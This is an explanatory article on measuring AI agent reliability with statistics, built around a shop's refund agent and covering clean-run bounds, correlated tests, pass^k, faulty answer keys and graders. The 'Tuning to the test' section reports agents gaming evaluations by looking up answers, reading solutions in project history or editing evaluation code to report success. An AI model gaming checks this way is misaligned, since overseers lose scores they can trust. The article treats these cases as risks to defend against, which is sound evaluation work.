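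This starting assumption seems too pessimistic for the refund agent, because nobody would put an agent in front of customers if they thought there was an even chance that it fails more than half the time. But a less pessimistic assumption usually changes the result less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini found that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with extremely strong beliefs. If a system must have a median time to failure of a million hours and the team can test it for only 1,000 hours, the team can conclude that it meets the requirement only if they almost believed so before testing.

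### Failure rates too low to test

If a wrong refund costs $20,000, the tolerable failure rate is 0.01%. The shop would need about 30,000 clean refunds to show that its agent met this limit, which would take just over four years. Butler and Finelli did this kind of calculation for aircraft control at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

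They also asked whether a team could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Real software also contains many rare faults. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years.

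Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs but engineers can test each one quickly, a short test can cover years of use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli dismissed this exception as irrelevant to flight control, which processes ten or more inputs a second, but it matters for AI agents. The shop's agent handles only 20 refunds a day, and the shop could run hundreds of copies of it on simulated customers overnight.

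The simulation then becomes a source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They thought this made it more important to ask whether the test equipment and the software that marks the answers could be trusted. They also rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

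### The premises of the argument

Getting from "598 clean refunds" to "a failure rate below 0.5%" takes more than arithmetic. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, wrote for engineers who want to put their operating hours into a formula and read off a safety level. They say this generally won't work, because the conditions for using the formula don't hold. Applied to an agent, the argument has four premises:

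1. The outcome of each run is independent of the outcomes of earlier runs.
2. The probability of failure stays constant.
3. Future requests have the same distribution as past ones.
4. The team detects every failure, without false alarms.

If all four hold, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's future failure rate is below 3/*n*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, similarly warns that its certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, and that they can change substantially if those assumptions change.

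Ladkin and Littlewood also require software to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. AI agents don't meet this requirement. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, reports that a model's output can vary between runs even with its randomness setting at zero, because of how computers round numbers and group requests. This variation doesn't invalidate the bound if it is independent on each run, because it can then be treated as part of the input. Anything that carries over from one run to the next is a problem for the bound.

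**Memory.** Ladkin and Littlewood want software to start each run from a known state. Their example of how easily this can fail is the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup because it uses the contents to generate random numbers. An agent that saves notes about past cases carries over far more. If it wrongly notes that a product is always refundable, it may repeat the mistake for every customer who bought it.

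Their solution is to treat everything between two resets as a single run. If the shop clears the agent's memory every night, a month counts as 30 trials rather than 600, and 30 clean days put an upper bound of about 9.5% on the share of bad days. If a bad day means one wrong refund, the bound on wrong refunds is still about 0.5%. But if one bad note makes all 20 of the day's refunds wrong, the agent could be getting up to about 9.5% of its refunds wrong. An agent whose memory is never cleared is still on its first run, so the formula gives no useful bound.

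**Shared prompts.** A mistake in the prompt can make many runs fail for the same reason. If the requests arrive independently, the runs are still independent and the mistake only raises *p*. The runs stop being independent when similar requests arrive together. If a product recall brings in requests in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, 600 refunds amount to 60 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 5%. Running ten copies of the agent with the same prompt doesn't help if they all work through the same recall.

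**Constant probability.** If the failure rate varies during the test but runs are independent, the bound still applies to the average rate over the test period. This is because the chance that every run is clean is no higher than if each run had the average failure probability. The team can apply the bound to next month only if the rate stays constant. A new model version, an edited prompt or a growing store of notes could raise the rate immediately after the count ends.

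Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs, which for an agent are its requests, be identical in the old and new settings, "not merely similar". They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Its operating history might not include that combination, because maintenance isn't normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new setting, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same. They also recount a test of software whose developers had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

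No shop can show that its future customers will be identical to its past ones, so a literal reading would rule out the method for almost any agent. It is more useful to estimate how much a difference could matter. If 1% of next month's requests are of a kind the agent has never handled, and it fails on all of them, they add about one percentage point to its failure rate, which alone is twice the refund agent's limit.

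Littlewood's account of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows what assessors can do when test demands don't match real ones. The original target for the station's main software protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers tested the software intensively before it was licensed, but the tests weren't statistically representative of real demands, so the assessors couldn't use the formula. Experts considered the tests alongside evidence about the code and how it was written, and agreed that together they supported only a weaker claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. A re-examination of the plant's wider safety case found that this was enough. Engineers carried out extensive statistical testing after licensing.

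### Repeating the same tasks

Teams often test an agent several times on each task in a limited set. Suppose a team takes a random sample of 100 past refund requests, runs the agent 30 times on each, and gets 3,000 clean runs. The formula's upper bound of 0.1% for 3,000 clean runs would be right only if each run had used a separately sampled request.

The agent may always fail on some tasks. One attempt is enough to expose such a task, so the other 29 add nothing. For these tasks, the team has only 100 trials, and the upper bound on their share of all requests is 2.95%, which is nearly 30 times as high as 0.1% and about six times the shop's limit. Such tasks do occur in practice. METR found that a GPT-5 agent failed every time on about a third of the longer tasks it was given.

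Repeating the same task helps catch intermittent failures. If the agent fails a task 10% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss the problem, while 30 attempts have a 96% chance of exposing it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* uses repeats for this purpose and blocks a release unless the agent passes every safety case on every attempt. But a team with a fixed number of runs learns more about the overall failure rate from trying new requests than from repeating old ones, provided it can check the answers.

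### Failures that the check misses

If a check catches only a share *d* of failures, a run looks like a failure with probability *pd* rather than *p*. A clean record therefore puts a bound of 3/*n* on *pd*, and the bound on the failure rate itself becomes

*p* < 3/(*nd*)

If the shop's reviewers catch 80% of wrong refunds, 598 apparently clean refunds give an upper bound of about 0.63% on the rate of wrong refunds, and the shop would need 748 to lower that bound to 0.5%. If they catch half, it would need 1,196.

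The shop can estimate *d* by planting known errors in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they find. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. It is also a poor guide to errors that the agent and the checker are both prone to. If an AI model checks the refunds and misreads the same clause of the policy as the agent, *d* is zero for that kind of error, and no number of clean runs will put an upper bound on how often that error occurs. Evaluation graders can miss errors in the same way.

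*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that its count includes only runs that a person approved, and that promoting the agent removes this approval step. An agent that proposes a wrong refund 10% of the time can have a perfect record of completed refunds if the reviewer stops every bad one. That record reflects the quality of the reviewer. To learn about the agent, the team has to count each rejected proposal as a failure.

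### When more clean runs lower confidence

A team can rarely be certain that its runs are independent, and even slight doubt can matter a great deal. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that doubt in the calculation. Their model has two unknowns: *x*, the probability that a run fails, and *λ*, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Runs are independent if *λ* equals *x*. If *λ* is 1, every run has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of passing any number of tests is 1 − *x*.

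Salako and Zhao then considered three assessors who expected a failure rate of about one in 10,000, with varying degrees of confidence. Each also thought there was a 5% chance that successive outcomes were positively correlated. For each assessor, they calculated the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. As clean tests accumulated, that confidence rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. If the assessors had assumed that outcomes were independent, their confidence would have kept rising towards certainty.

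A simpler calculation for the refund agent shows how this can happen. Suppose the shop starts with these beliefs:

- a 75% chance that the agent is good and fails on 0.1% of refunds
- a 20% chance that it is bad and fails on 2%, and that the shop's check would catch the failures
- a 5% chance that it is bad and that the check cannot see its failures

| Clean refunds | Probability that the agent is good |
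|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 600 | 89% |
| 3,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% |

The first 200 clean refunds nearly rule out a bad agent with a working check. After that, further clean refunds start to suggest that the check is broken, since a broken check passes every refund. A good agent would fail an average of three times in 3,000 refunds, and has only a 5% chance of not failing at all.

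Salako and Zhao give similar explanations for their result. The tests may be unusually easy, or the software that marks them may be missing failures. They found that allowing for negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely, had no noticeable effect.

Salako and Zhao's results are worst cases, and a team may have good reasons to think its situation is better. If the team has little doubt that its tests are independent, the two methods give similar answers for a long time before they diverge. The results also change if the software could be free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* considers a nuclear protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults. Clean tests then never reduce the assessor's confidence, but they can't make the assessor certain. With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence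 levels off at about 93%. The possibility of fault-free software won't help most AI agents. Salako and Zhao say that self-driving software can't be expected to be free of faults because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same seems true of an agent built on a language model.

A few failures can increase confidence in the agent. In the refund example, if the check had caught one wrong refund in 3,000, the shop would know that the check worked, and the probability that the agent was good would rise from 43% to nearly 100%. Salako and Zhao find the same effect in their model, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation. But each failure also means that the team needs many more clean runs. If the failures are isolated and the assessor began by strongly suspecting positive correlation, the worst-case confidence stays at zero whatever happens next. Planting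 known errors is an easier way to test the check, and the shop doesn't have to wait for a real error to harm a customer.

### Reducing the number of runs with other evidence

The figure of 598 doesn't account for what the team knew before it started counting. The team may already have test results, experience with a similar agent or a good understanding of how the software around the agent limits its mistakes. In principle, such evidence can reduce the number of clean runs needed.

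To estimate an agent's failure rate from clean runs, Bayesian inference requires an expert to first assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started a line of work, now called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the expert states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that this agent fails at most once in 1,000 refunds". The method then finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief.

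In this example, the least favourable case puts the whole 80% at a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, and the other 20% just above the shop's 0.5% limit. If the runs are independent, the team needs 389 clean refunds to become 95% confident that the agent meets the limit, which takes ten days less than the 598 required by the simple formula. An expert who was initially 50% confident would need 734, and one who was already 95% confident would need none, so the source of the initial figure matters a lot.

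The same approach can predict future runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest probability that the next *m* runs will be clean, given partial beliefs of this kind. Suppose the shop is 90% confident that its agent fails at most once in 10,000 refunds. Before any testing, the chance that the next 600 refunds will be clean is at least 85%. A test of 600 clean refunds raises that minimum to 92%, so most of the assurance comes from what the shop already believed. If the shop is instead 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 refunds, the minimum is only 49% before the test and 53% after it.

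Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that teams could justify such beliefs from the way they build software. They applied Laplace's rule to development methods. If a company has built five agents in the same way and all five were reliable enough, the sixth has a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of being reliable enough too. Even this assumes that the agents are similar in the ways that matter and that someone measured how reliable the first five were. Littlewood and Strigini thought both assumptions were usually optimistic, and noted that software engineers had long made strong claims for particular methods with little evidence.

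## What a pass-rate floor on an evaluation shows

A team can evaluate an agent before it deals with any customers, and promote it only if its score reaches the pass-rate floor. The shop might work out the right answers to 200 past refund requests and promote the agent if it gets at least 95% right.

A 95% floor is far too low for the refund agent to work alone. It allows 5% of refunds to be wrong, which is ten times the shop's limit of 0.5% and averages one wrong refund a day at 20 refunds a day. But floors near 95% are common, and a team can easily think an agent has met one when it hasn't.

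### The score and the lower bound

If the agent passes 192 of the 200 tasks, it scores 96%, which is above the floor. But the tasks are a sample of the requests it could receive, and an agent that would fall below the floor on all requests can score above it on a sample by luck. An agent that would pass 93% of all requests has about a one in six chance of scoring 95% or more on 200 of them.

The 95% lower bound allows for this luck. It is the true pass rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. For *f* failures in *n* tasks, the bound is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the failure rate that solves

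Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *f*

and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. With no failures, this is the formula for clean runs.

| Failures in 200 tasks | Score | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| 8 | 96% | 92.9% |

With eight failures, the evidence supports a pass rate of at least about 93%, so the team hasn't shown that the agent meets the floor. Four or fewer failures would have shown that it does. The last row of the table doesn't show that the agent is below 95% either. Its pass rate may well be higher, and the team needs more tasks to find out. If the agent kept scoring 96%, about 1,300 tasks would be enough.

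Requiring the lower bound to clear the floor turns away some good agents. An agent that truly passes 97% of requests has only a 28% chance of failing four or fewer of the 200 tasks, while one that passes 99% has a 95% chance. A team that finds this too strict can write more tasks or choose a lower floor, but it should do so before it sees the score. Even a perfect score on 200 tasks gives a lower bound of only 98.5%, so 200 tasks are too few to show that the agent meets the shop's real requirement of 99.5%.

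### More tasks or more attempts

A team can cheaply repeat the tasks it already has, although, as with clean runs, this adds less evidence than new tasks would. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how much this helps. In their model, the team draws *M* tasks at random and the agent attempts each one *N* times. Each task has its own true success probability *ρ*, and *τ*² is the variance of *ρ* from task to task. The variance of the average score is then

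*τ*²/*M* + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/(*MN*)

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, since a different 200 requests would have included more or fewer of the kinds this agent tends to fail. The second term comes from variation in the agent's results on a single task. Only the second term contains *N*, so extra attempts can shrink it towards zero but don't change the first.

How much this matters depends on how the agent fails. Two refund agents might both pass 96% of the time, but one fails at random on 4% of attempts at any request, while the other always fails on the same 4% of requests. The table gives the standard error of the score, or how far it typically is from the true pass rate, in percentage points.

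| Agent | 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 200 tasks, 10 attempts each | 2,000 tasks, 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always fails on the same requests | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With one attempt per task, the two terms always add up to the same total for a given pass rate, so the calculation for 192 of 200 needed no correction. With repeated attempts, a team that counts every run as a separate task will be overconfident. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. The average score is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

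Published results sometimes contain this mistake. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 43.5%, plus or minus 3.3 points. That margin was calculated from individual trials. The paper's figures imply a margin of about 5 points if the task is the unit, which is the right choice for estimating how the agent would do on other coding work. If only those 284 tasks are of interest, more attempts would eventually remove the uncertainty.

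Repeating tasks can still be sensible when new ones are expensive. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the smallest variance when the number of attempts per task is the square root of

(cost of a task ÷ cost of an attempt) × (E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] ÷ *τ*²)

If a task costs $20 to write and check, an attempt costs 20 cents, and the two variances are equal, the team should run each task ten times. All of this assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the requests the agent will receive. If the tasks don't resemble live use, running them more times won't correct the problem.

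### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Repeated attempts also show how steady the agent is, and three measures are in common use. For a task on which the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the standard estimators are:

| Measure | Meaning | Estimator | 8 successes in 10, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Probability that one attempt succeeds | *c*/*n* | 80% |
| pass@*k* | Probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds | 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) | 100% |
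| pass^*k* | Probability that all *k* attempts succeed | C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) | 2.2% |

The score for a whole evaluation is the average over its tasks. pass@*k* suits work where someone can recognise a good answer among several, such as a programmer choosing between patches. It is the wrong measure for refunds, because a correct second attempt doesn't recover money wrongly paid out on the first.

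The 2.2% in the last row comes from Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a framework from PayPal for testing agents on simulated customers. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten attempts, and only one contains eight successes, so the estimate is 1/45. Agarwal's team interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

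The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is correct. But with ten attempts and *k* = 8, it can only take values of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the estimates average 17%, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and 62% of tests give 2.2% or less. If one of the two failures had been a success, the estimate would have been 20% instead of 2.2%.

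Raising the observed rate to the eighth power doesn't solve the problem because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, this method is biased upwards. For the same agent it gives 29% on average. Ten attempts are too few for either method. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 96%, and so with a pass^8 from 0.3% to 74%. Even 100 attempts at a task would leave a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the pass^8 estimate. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, so pass^8 can be informative for a large evaluation even when it isn't for a single task.

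Agarwal's team also treats repeats of one task as different customers. Of the two refund agents that each pass 96% of the time, the one that fails at random has a pass^8 of 72%, while the one that always fails on the same requests has a pass^8 of 96%. Yet both have a 72% chance of serving eight unrelated customers correctly, because that chance depends only on the average pass rate. A high pass^*k* means that customers who come back with the same request will get the same result.

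One simple way to use pass^*k* in a promotion rule is to attempt each task five times, count it as passed only if all five attempts succeed, and calculate the lower bound from the number of tasks. If 192 of 200 tasks pass, the lower bound on pass^5 is 92.9%. This bound also holds for pass@1, which can't be lower than pass^5.

### What repeated runs have found

Most recent results show a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In tests by Raghavendra's team, GPT-5.4 completed 43.5% of the coding tasks on an average trial but only 29.2% on all three trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.6% on an average trial and 14.4% on all three. The gap was smaller for Sonnet 4.6 on desktop tasks, where Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured 70.2% on a single run and 61.2% on all three.

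Agarwal's team tested a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2, running each combination of task and simulated customer 16 times. When the task was to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund, the agent succeeded on 88% to 94% of attempts, and pass^8 was between 23% and 50%. A single success accounts for that whole range, since 14 successes in 16 give a pass^8 of 23% and 15 give 50%. The agent succeeded on all 16 attempts at two other tasks, paying a bill and withdrawing money, which the team calls perfectly reliable. But 16 successes in 16 are compatible with a failure rate of 17%, at which pass^8 would be only 22%.

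The evidence that scores fall when an agent must pass each task several times is much stronger than the evidence for how far they fall on any one task. A team that has seen its agent pass each task once should expect a lower score if it requires five passes, but it can't use somebody else's benchmark to estimate the size of the drop.

### Choosing how much to review

The shop can use a floor to decide whether to promote the agent, but it could also let the agent issue most refunds alone and have staff check the rest. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test this kind of arrangement in *READY or Not*, a framework from the data company Scale AI. They set a floor for the agent and its reviewers together, then look for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

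Their example is the auditing of hospital records. An agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states how confident it is. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the hospital accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews it. When the agent handles a share *c* of cases alone and gets a share *a* of them right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the others right, the reliability of the whole system is

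*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Raising the threshold sends more cases to reviewers, which costs more but usually removes more of the agent's errors than of its correct answers.

The team ran 16 systems on 750 cases and split the cases at random into two halves of 375. For each system, it used the first half to choose the threshold that needed the least review while reaching an estimated reliability of 81%. It then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability on the second half was at least 76%.

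Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified when the team included the extra five points in the first stage, and only 46% did without them. The margin helps because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases does so partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to other cases.

At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. Two of them had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, this measure had almost no correlation with accuracy.

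The system that failed, GLM-5.2, would have passed a rule based on the observed score. Its estimated reliability was 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases going to review, but its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro formally qualified, but it used only five different confidence values, and the procedure's threshold sent every case to a clinician.

The exact review figures depend more than the headline comparison suggests on where a model's usable thresholds happen to fall. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's stated confidence predicted its errors better, yet Qwen had a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen had no usable threshold near the target and overshot it by 11 points. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also overshot, by 10 and 7 points. Chatrath's team therefore recommends comparing systems over a range of targets.

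A larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The team assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, including those the agent found hardest. It reports that Sonnet 5 would still qualify with reviewer accuracy as low as 68%, and GPT-5.4 with accuracy as low as 81%. A hospital could measure its own reviewers' accuracy and compare it with those thresholds.

The refund agent needs to be much more reliable, and a confidence signal as good as Sonnet 5's might not be enough to help it. The less confident half of Sonnet 5's answers contained about 70% of its errors. Suppose a refund agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and its confidence predicts errors equally well. If staff check the less confident half and catch 90% of the mistakes in it, about 0.37% of refunds still go wrong. Compared with checking everything, the shop saves $1 per refund on review but loses about $1.07 more per refund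 to mistakes, so it should keep checking everything until the agent's confidence predicts errors better.

### Wrong answer keys

All these calculations treat each pass or fail as correct, but the answer key is often wrong. The audit that Rabanser and colleagues relied on found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues checked the tasks separately and found problems in 25 (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026). In nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

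Other audits have found many errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports that 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, were wrong, and that 47 of those were unchanged after the maintainers updated the benchmark. A manual review during the construction of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests service agents on emotional customers, found that 101 of 580 tasks needed correction.

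The best-studied case is SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks graded by software tests. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

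An answer key that marks right answers wrong holds back good agents. If ten of the shop's 200 answers have this error, a perfect agent scores 95%. Marking wrong answers right is worse for a promotion decision, because bad agents pass and nobody has a reason to complain.

The shop can check for both kinds of error before it trusts a score. Kirgis's team began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse, since a strong agent's failure is often a sign that the answer key is wrong. Zhang's team tests the grader on solutions already known to be right or wrong. It has to accept a correct solution, reject some wrong ones and give the same verdict three times. The team also removes individual checks from the grader to see whether any of the test solutions reveals that a check is missing. For refunds, the wrong solutions could be a payment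 to the wrong account, a payment of the wrong amount, and a polite message with no payment.

### Graders that miss failures

A written key can't cover everything an agent might say or do, so many teams have an AI model grade the runs. If the grader passes a share *g* of good runs and a share *b* of bad ones, and the agent's true pass rate is *p*, the score it reports is *gp* + *b*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives a correction:

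*p* = (reported score − *b*) ÷ (*g* − *b*)

Suppose a grader passes 96% of an agent's runs. If it passes every good run and 40% of bad ones, the true pass rate is 93.3%. If it instead fails 1% of good runs and still passes 40% of bad ones, the true rate is 94.9%, because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

The team can estimate the formula's *g* and *b* by having people grade a sample of runs without seeing the model's verdicts. *SALUS* similarly combines a hand-checked random sample with the measured accuracy of an automatic checker to estimate how many tasks in a whole benchmark are wrong. But a good agent produces few failures from which to estimate the grader's miss rate. If the grader missed 8 of 20 known failures, its true miss rate could be anything from about 22% to 61%. With *g* at 99%, the corrected pass rate then lies between 92% and 96%, not counting the uncertainty from sampling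 tasks. For an evaluation of 200 refunds, it may be easier to have a person grade them all, which takes less than seven hours at two minutes each.

Adding more model graders helps less than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. *Taxi* (2026) describes a test in which four AI models judged whether 2,737 security warnings about computer code were genuine. All four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. A single code repository accounted for about half of the shared errors, but even without it the models were wrong together nearly five times as often as expected by chance. One confusing clause in a refund policy could similarly lead a whole panel of graders to make the same mistake.

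Where possible, the grader should check what the agent did instead of what it wrote, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. Zhang's team tells its graders to compare the database before and after the run, and to consult the conversation only for things the database can't show. In the PayPal tests, a model that judged conversations failed a run with an impatient customer because the task seemed incomplete. The team then checked the final state of the account in 16 further runs and found that the agent had succeeded in all of them.

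### Tuning to the test

Scores also lose their meaning as a team works to raise them. If the shop edits the prompt to fix the eight failures and runs the same 200 tasks again, the agent may well score 100%. Some of that improvement will carry over to other requests, but some will come from instructions that fit only those eight. Trying many versions is as risky here as with clean runs. If ten versions each truly pass 93% of requests and their results are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will score 95% or more on the 200 tasks.

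Chatrath's team applies the usual remedy of developing the agent on one set of tasks and basing the permission decision on another. If the agent fails on the held-out set and the team changes anything in response, the team needs new held-out tasks for the next decision. Creating them takes a lot of work for a research benchmark but less for the shop, which receives enough requests to build a new set of 200 every ten days.

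Agents themselves can also exploit the test. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which agents found the answers in online copies of a benchmark, read the solution in a project's later history, or edited the evaluation code so that it reported success. Zhang's team describes an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving any tasks. The graders ran inside an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted any output from it. A team can prevent much of this by keeping its tasks private and running the grader where the agent can't reach it. Kirgis's team argues that someone also has to read the logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut.

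### Averages and severe failures

Even an accurate score counts every failure equally. The score on the shop's test would be 96% whether all eight failures were refunds a few dollars short, or seven were and the eighth was a $20,000 payment to a fraudster.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists failures of different severity from the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks. One agent refunded $200 when the policy allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Kirgis's team looked at tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

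An average can also rise while parts of the work get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training. Its score on banking support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but its pass rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls were probably due to chance.

The alternative is a zero-tolerance rule, under which one severe failure blocks promotion regardless of the average. AWS uses such a rule for unauthorised tool calls in hostile tests. Such a rule prevents an agent from offsetting a dangerous act with good work elsewhere, and people can apply it without agreeing on weights.

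But a zero-tolerance rule is easier to pass when the test is short. An agent that fails severely once in 1,000 runs has a 96% chance of passing a test of 40 runs and a 37% chance of passing one of 1,000. A team under pressure to promote the agent has an incentive to keep the test at 40 runs, although 40 clean runs are compatible with a severe failure rate of 7%. So the rule has to set a minimum number of runs as well as a maximum number of failures.

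False alarms can also make a reliable agent fail. If a grader wrongly reports a severe failure in 1% of runs, a faultless agent has an 87% chance of failing a 200-run test that allows no severe failures. Someone therefore has to review each report. The team should also write down what counts as severe before testing, or it may be tempted to reclassify a single failure that would keep the agent from passing.

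Costs can help decide which failures need this treatment. One failure in 200 tasks suggests a rate of about 0.5%, so a $10 failure adds about 5 cents to the expected cost of each refund, and a $20,000 failure adds about $100. Removing the reviewer saves the shop only $2 per refund. The shop can leave the $10 failures to an averaged floor, because a few of them don't change the decision. That floor is the wrong rule for a $20,000 failure, because it counts the failure as half a percentage point when one is enough to change the decision. Chatrath and colleagues allow for something in between, an optional limit on the probability of a named severe event. This limit is fairer to an agent that had one unlucky run, but the team needs far more tasks to show that the agent meets it.

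Neither kind of rule protects much against failures as rare and severe as the exposure of bank details. Even if the agent passes all 200 tasks, failures that cost $20,000 each could still cost almost $300 per refund on average. A cap on the amount the agent may send would reduce that loss more cheaply than testing it on more tasks.

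## What the evaluation covers and what it leaves out

An evaluation score describes the agent's performance only on the population its tasks came from. If the shop drew its 200 tasks at random from last spring's refund requests, the score estimates how often the agent would have handled those requests correctly. If the shop began accepting gift cards in June, the score doesn't show how well the agent handles gift card refunds.

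*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability depends on the user as well as the model, because two people can run the same model and get different failure rates. The difference can be large. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. At those rates, about 34% of a company's lookups would fail if four in five of its substances had several statements, and about 9% if one in five did. The tests covered only nine substances, so both figures are rough.

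### The operational profile

An agent's operational profile lists the kinds of request it receives in live use and how often each occurs. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, describes how his team used one to test a call-forwarding service. Faxes accounted for 17% of the service's operations, so the team gave them 85 of the 500 test cases.

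If kind *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of requests and the agent fails on a share *θ*ₖ of them, then

overall failure rate = Σ *p*ₖ*θ*ₖ

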